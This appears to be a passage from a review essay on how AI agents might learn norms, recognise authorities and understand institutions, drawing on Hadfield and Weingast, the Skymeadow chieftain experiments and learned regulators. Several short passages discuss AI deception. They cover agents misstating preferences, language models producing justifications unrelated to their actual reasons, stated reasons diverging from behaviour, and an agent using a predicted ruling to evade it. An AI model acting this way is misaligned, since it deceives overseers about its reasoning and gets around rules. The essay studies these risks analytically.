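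Flexible bargaining creates another opportunity to deceive. In the concert game, the second player can claim to accept only Stravinsky when it would accept either, and a flexible partner will give way. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not disclose their preferences honestly, but their experiments assume each agent knows the other's rewards.

Thick models could give inspectors an explicit list of an agent's norms and reasons. This would help if the list controlled what the agent did, as it does in Oldenburg and Tan's planner. A contractualist justification written by a language model is less reassuring, because the model might have written an equally good one for a decision it reached on other grounds. One open question that Edelman and colleagues list is how to stop agents from manipulating others by falsely claiming principled commitments.

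## What would it take for an agent to understand what an institution is for?

A moderator who doubts a forum's rule can ask the forum's owner, and neighbours who disagree about a fence can go to court. The owner and the court are both classification institutions, because they decide what counts as a breach. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) use a small model to work out what such an institution does for a group and what properties it needs to do it.

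### Boycotting on someone else's behalf

In the model, a seller deals separately with two buyers, Anna and Ben, who pay in advance in every period. Occasionally the seller can cut a corner, for example by switching to another delivery service. Whether this ruins the purchase depends on the buyer's business. A factory that keeps no spare stock may lose a day's work to a late delivery that another buyer wouldn't notice. No court or police force can make the seller pay, so all a buyer can do is stop buying for a while.

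Suppose the goods are worth 10 to a buyer and sell for 6, and proper delivery costs the seller 3, leaving a profit of 3. Cutting a corner saves the seller 3 but can make the goods worthless. Everyone values next period's money at 90% of today's. If Anna alone boycotts the seller for one period, the seller loses a profit worth 2.7 today, which is less than the 3 it saved. If Ben joins her, the loss is 5.4. The seller therefore has reason to deal honestly with Anna only if it expects Ben to boycott too.

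Neither Ben nor the seller knows which deliveries are ruinous for Anna. Announcing her complaints afterwards wouldn't help, because the seller can't avoid an offence it can't predict. A boycott also hurts Ben, because if the seller cheats him in one period out of five, a purchase still earns him 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 on average.

A classification institution, such as a council of elders or a merchants' guild, solves the problem of knowledge by publishing rulings that let the buyers and the seller all predict which shortcuts it will condemn. It can't punish anyone itself, but Anna and Ben then boycott the seller for taking those shortcuts, whatever they privately think of the rulings.

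Ben joins boycotts to protect himself. If he keeps buying after a condemned act, Anna and the seller conclude that he no longer finds the arrangement worthwhile. They stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller starts cheating both buyers whenever it can. If the institution condemns a fraction r of the acts that would ruin Ben's purchases, deterring those acts raises his average profit by 0.2 × r × 10 = 2r in every later period, which is worth 18r today. Giving up 2 now to join a boycott is therefore worthwhile if r is at least 1/9, or about 11%. If Ben were less patient and valued the next period's profit at 70% of today's, r would have to be at least 43%. Any doubt about whether Anna will keep boycotting raises the threshold.

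In a later review, Hadfield and Weingast explain why they assume so little. Theories that start with a government able to punish don't explain how people build order without one, nor do those that start with a preference for fairness explain where that preference comes from.

A weakness of the model is that deterrence requires every buyer to join the boycott. In the group of six onlookers from the first section, the potential offender would still comply if one onlooker stopped punishing, so the fear of ending the order is a much weaker reason for each onlooker to punish. The model also shows only that such an order can last once people expect it, not how a group establishes it. If nobody expects boycotts, Ben loses 2 by boycotting alone and changes nothing.

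### What the institution has to be like

Hadfield and Weingast derive several features of a working institution from the buyers' need to act together. Each can be traced through the example.

- **Clarity.** If Anna and Ben interpret a ruling differently, one of them boycotts alone, and the seller comes out ahead.
- **Generality.** A ruling about one late delivery in March protects nobody in April unless it also covers similar cases.
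- **Stability.** Ben gives up 2 today in return for protection later. If the institution may reverse itself next month, he gets nothing for it.
- **Neutrality.** If the institution favours Anna and condemns only 5% of the acts that hurt Ben, he falls below his 11% threshold and stops boycotting. Anna then loses her protection as well.
- **Openness.** Buyers need a way to bring their own complaints, or the institution won't learn what hurts them.

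Legal philosophers have long treated such features as marks of the rule of law. In this model, an institution needs them to keep its volunteers.

The model doesn't require the seller's approval, though. The institution only has to satisfy the people whose help it needs for punishment. So it seems a stable order could treat everyone else badly, as the norm that exploits a tenth member did in the previous section.

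### Changing one rule and keeping the rest

Drivers once had no legal duty to wear a seat belt, but many places now require it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives this as an example of a group changing what it punishes and, after a period of adjustment, carrying on as normal.

The example of the three onlookers from the first section shows why an institution makes this easier. Each onlooker punishes what they regard as a breach with probability 0.5, each punishment takes 2 from the offender, and a driver who dislikes belts gains 2 by leaving the belt off. If belts spread by example alone, perhaps only one onlooker starts to object. The expected penalty is then 1, so the driver leaves the belt off, and the other two onlookers see little sign that anything has changed. If a legislature whose decisions all three follow passes a law, they can all start objecting in the same week.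 This raises the expected penalty to 3, so the driver wears the belt.

Their other rules survive because onlookers have the same reason to enforce them as before. Onlookers still punish theft, for example, because the same legislature still forbids it. Hadfield and Weingast borrow Hart's distinction between rules about behaviour and rules about how to change the rules. A group that has only rules about behaviour must wait for habits to drift before its rules change.

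When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, a newcomer that has learned only a list of punished acts will keep driving without a belt until enough people have objected. If it has instead learned that people there punish whatever the legislature forbids, it only needs to hear about the new law to start wearing one.

### Obedience, authority and purpose

An AI system might steer a boat into a harbour where a harbour master and a retired captain both give orders. If its designers have told it to obey the harbour master, it can follow every order correctly without knowing anything about the harbour.

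The agent knows more if it can work out whose orders count. For example, skippers who ignore the harbour master may face no penalty, while those who ignore the captain can't buy fuel. The captain is then the authority, regardless of who holds the official title.

One night a wreck blocks the main channel. The captain is asleep and has never given an order about wrecks. The system has to predict what the captain would decide and what the other skippers will expect. If it knows that earlier orders always left a way out for the lifeboat, it can keep the remaining gap clear.

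Engineers have known for decades how to make software agents obey rules. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes electronic institutions, which are software systems that admit agents, specify their roles and rules, and apply sanctions. For buildings, Ghoroghi would also make some breaches impossible. A computer model of the building would check each command, such as one to the heating, and block forbidden ones. An agent in such a building doesn't need to know that the rule exists. The checker can be wrong, so Ghoroghi wants someone to audit it and a way to challenge wrongly blocked commands.

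### Which chieftain does the village follow?

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language-model agent can identify an authority. The agent is a newcomer to Skymeadow, an invented farming village, and is told to "be a good citizen". Villagers can harvest five kinds of fruit, and the village supposedly does better if everyone harvests the same one. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The villagers choose according to a fixed program and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit.

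The researchers compared an ordinary agent with one that had a normative module. For each action the agent considers, the module checks whether the village would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. It gives each chieftain a weight, which it lowers whenever that chieftain's judgment doesn't match the village's. If each mistake halves the weight, a chieftain who is wrong three times falls from 1 to 0.125, and one who is always right then counts eight times as much.

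In the first experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With one villager present, the agent with the module still picked apples, more often when there were more kinds of fruit. Sarkar and colleagues consider this reasonable because one villager barely counts as a community. With five villagers, the agent almost never picked apples. The ordinary agent kept picking a high proportion of apples despite the criticism.

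In the second experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers followed one of them. The agent with the module followed that chieftain at least 90% of the time in every setting. The ordinary agent often failed to, especially when few villagers were there to correct it.

The module clearly helped, although the researchers ran each setting only three times, and with GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. It is less clear that the agent identified an authority. In both experiments, a newcomer that ignored the chieftains and copied its neighbours' fruit would have got a perfect score. Some villagers also revealed the answer by naming the chieftain when they scolded others for disobedience. In a stricter test, the chieftain whom the villagers obey would switch from apples to plums, and the newcomer would have to choose before anyone else. An agent that copied its neighbours'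 earlier choices would then pick apples, and only one that knew which chieftain they obeyed would pick plums.

An agent's stated reasons may also have little to do with its behaviour. In one printed conversation, the characters reject the chieftain's call for apples and remind each other that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest, but all four then pick bananas.

### An altar for reinforcement learners

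*Normative Modules* relies on a model trained on a great deal of text about chiefs and villages. *Altared Environments*, an anonymous preprint based on the same theory, places a visible institution among agents that start with no prior knowledge.

Sixteen reinforcement learners play a version of the berry-planting game that Vinitsky and colleagues used, in which the group does best by planting a single colour. An agent can fire a beam that takes 10 points from its target. The preprint compares three versions:

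- With free sanctioning, firing neither gains nor loses the shooter anything, and no rule exists.
- With a hidden rule, the shooter gains 10 for hitting any agent that isn't marked red, the sign of having recently planted red berries, and loses 10 for hitting a red one.
- With an altar, the rewards are the same, but a patch in the middle of the map shows a red berry. An agent that steps on it keeps the image in a memory slot.

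With free sanctioning, no colour became dominant. With either form of the rule, red eventually made up more than 95% of the berries, but groups with an altar reached that share sooner and earned more throughout training. Agents in the altar groups also punished correctly more and more often. Agents under the hidden rule gradually stopped punishing, and several kept eating without planting.

This result is puzzling because the altar showed red throughout the experiment. An agent could learn from the rewards alone to shoot anyone who wasn't red, and an image that never changes adds no information about which colour to enforce. Perhaps, as the preprint conjectures, the altar helped by giving the network a steadier signal to connect with the rewards. The experimenters could test whether the agents were reading the altar by replacing its red berry with a green one after training. Agents that had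 learned to consult the altar would soon start punishing those who planted red. The preprint predicts that such agents will adapt quickly to new institutions, but leaves changing norms and conflicting altars to future work.

### When the learner makes the rules

An agent might learn more about what rules are for by writing them. Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, trained a regulator for five players who share a resource such as a fishery. Each player may take up to 1,500 units per turn. After every round, the stock R grows by 0.3 × R × (1 − R/50,000). Growth peaks at 3,750 units when R is 25,000, which is enough for each player to take 750 units per round indefinitely. If all five take the maximum every round, starting from a stock of that size, they exhaust it in the fifth round.

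The regulator sees how much of the stock is left and how fast it has been recovering. It sets a limit on each player's consumption and, in half of the versions, the size of the fine for exceeding it. The players share one policy, but each is rewarded for its own consumption. The regulator's reward is the players' total reward.

The regulator did best when it could revise the rule every 50 turns. With that schedule, total consumption reached about 600,000 units an episode, roughly four fifths of what the formula allows over 1,000 turns. Later in training it fell by a third, which the researchers attributed to instability in the learning method. Regulators that could act only every 200 or 500 turns did worse, probably because the stock could collapse before they reacted. Higher fines generally led to more consumption in the long run. Letting the regulator choose the size of the fine made no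 noticeable difference.

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) gave a learner control over reputations instead of fines. They simulated 100 agents. In each encounter, a donor can give up 1 to provide another agent with 10. Some agents always help, some never do, and some help only those with a good reputation. A norm determines whether the donor's reputation becomes good or bad, based on whether the donor helped and whether the other agent's reputation was good or bad. With two possible verdicts for each of these four cases, there are 16 norms. Under Image Score, refusing to help always gives the donor a bad reputation, whereas under Stern Judging, refusing someone with a bad reputation gives the donor a good one.

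The learner watches some encounters, chooses the norm for the next ones and earns a reward equal to the rate of cooperation. Meanwhile the agents tend to imitate whichever strategy is doing better. Cooperation was generally higher when the learner saw more encounters, though the increase wasn't steady. When the learner saw 1,000 encounters at a time, it could bring about cooperation from many more starting points than when it saw one.

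One observation is of little use in this set-up because it can't identify an agent that helps only those with good reputations. When such an agent helps someone with a good reputation, it looks like an agent that always helps, and when it refuses someone with a bad reputation, it looks like an agent that never helps. Yet the norm works only through these agents, since the others ignore reputation.

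The learner could do nothing for populations in which most agents either always helped or never did. If half always help and half never do, the helpers earn 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average and the refusers earn 5, so refusal spreads regardless of the norm. Hadfield and Weingast's institution would also have no effect if no buyer acted on its rulings.

Both learners adjust rules to serve a purpose, which none of the rule-following agents did. But their designers gave them that purpose as a number to maximise, so they didn't have to discover it. They also didn't have to win support for their rules. The regulator's fines apply automatically, and in Pires and colleagues' model the whole population adopts each new norm at once. If a human council changed its rules every 50 turns, people might well become less willing to enforce them, because that willingness depends on the rules being stable.

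### Institutions that AI agents can consult

In their Knight essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say they want to build both better AI agents and institutions for them. They call the surroundings that sustain a democracy the "democratic matrix", after the Latin word for womb. These include everyday commerce, such as an AI agent choosing suppliers for a large retailer.

Nobody can write instructions that cover every choice such an agent will face. When people make contracts, outside norms and laws fill the gaps. Those norms and laws also have gaps, partly because a rule general enough to be useful can't mention every case. Societies developed courts and similar bodies to settle what remains. The essay concludes that an agent must be able to predict how the relevant institution would classify an act and how likely people are to punish it. Hadfield (2025) similarly argues in *Alignment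 is social* that static documents such as constitutions are not enough.

The essay deliberately uses awkward examples, in which an agent with good general principles might still not know what the community expects. In one, a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. In a variant, the supplier has insulted a wealthy resident. In another, a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants its money before it delivers again.

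To help it find out, the essay proposes Model Specification Institutions. A trade association or a government would select people for a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury, under rules that AI developers don't control. These people would write a document of standards. The institution would turn it into example cases for training agents and run a service that agents could question while they work. The document might be enough for the agent to reject the official's request. The insult might go to a jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's verdict, which the institution would regularly check against real verdicts.

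The essay also proposes adapting institutions that already exist online. The organisations that certify a website's identity could certify that an agent meets standards of behaviour, and withdraw the certificate if it stops meeting them. Reputation systems, like those on shopping sites, could record how an agent has behaved and let others refuse to deal with it.

Nobody has yet tested whether the proposed institutions would work. They would make obedience much easier, but if a trade association, a city and a platform each run one, an agent has to work out which of them people follow. This is Skymeadow's problem again. The agent also has to notice that a case is doubtful before it will ask.

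The agenda's formal model describes an unknown community by a classification C, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or not; a scheme for how members respond to breaches; and the members' joint behaviour. The agent starts with beliefs about these and updates them with experience. The model doesn't include purpose as a component, but purpose could enter through the agent's starting beliefs. For example, an agent that believes councils usually rule for a reason would change its expectations about watering horses at a well after a ruling on washing clothes there. It would learn nothing about horses from that ruling if it treated every entry in C as separate.

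### A test for purpose

None of these experiments shows an agent grasping an institution's purpose. The chieftains and the altar always give a complete answer for the choice at hand, so the agents never face a case the rules don't cover. Hadfield and Weingast's theory doesn't explain how agents could handle such a case, because it assumes that the buyers and the seller can all extend past rulings to new cases in the same way.

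A suitable experiment could use two villages, each with a well beside a shrine. Both village councils have ruled many times that nobody may wash clothes at the well in the afternoon. The upper village lifts the ban in rainy weeks, and the lower village lifts it when the shrine is closed. Presumably the upper village wants to save water, and the lower village wants quiet for worshippers.

Then two new cases come up on a dry afternoon while the shrine is open. A potter wants to draw forty buckets without making a sound, and a boy wants to practise the drum by the well. No ruling covers either case, and there is no neighbour to copy.

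| | Forty silent buckets | Drumming by the well |
|---|---|---|
| Upper village (saves water) | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Lower village (protects quiet) | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |

The experimenter should count a case as solved only if the agent predicts it correctly in both villages. An agent that pays no attention to when the councils lift their bans cannot tell the villages apart. It solves no cases if it gives the same answer in both villages, and a quarter of them if it guesses at random.

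A strong language model would probably solve this puzzle if it were set out as above. The puzzle would be harder in the middle of an errand, with the rainy weeks and the closed shrine scattered through the model's experience. In LoSoNA's group chats, two models followed far more norms once a hint told them to look for one, which suggests that this difference matters.

Knowing what a ruling is for is also different from knowing what the council is for. The experimenter could test the latter by having the council start ruling in favour of its members' relatives. Someone who understands that the council exists to keep villagers punishing the same acts would expect the villagers to gradually abandon it, as Ben does when he falls below his threshold. An agent that had learned only to punish whatever the council condemns would keep doing so, perhaps alone.

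In a group whose rules never change, a rule's purpose has no effect on the agent's reward, which is why the blue-hat ban looked the same to the agent as a rule that protects the harvest. The purpose can affect reward when a council keeps making new rulings. If an agent trains in many villages and is penalised for acts that the council later condemns, knowing the council's reasons helps it avoid penalties. Training on reward then gives it an incentive to represent those reasons, but whether it would learn to do so needs to be tested.

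Such an agent might use what it learned only to avoid punishment, like Holmes's bad man. The experimenter could test for this by punishing only acts that come after the ruling. If an agent in the upper village expects a ban and draws its forty buckets the day before the council meets, it has correctly predicted the ruling and used that prediction to evade it.
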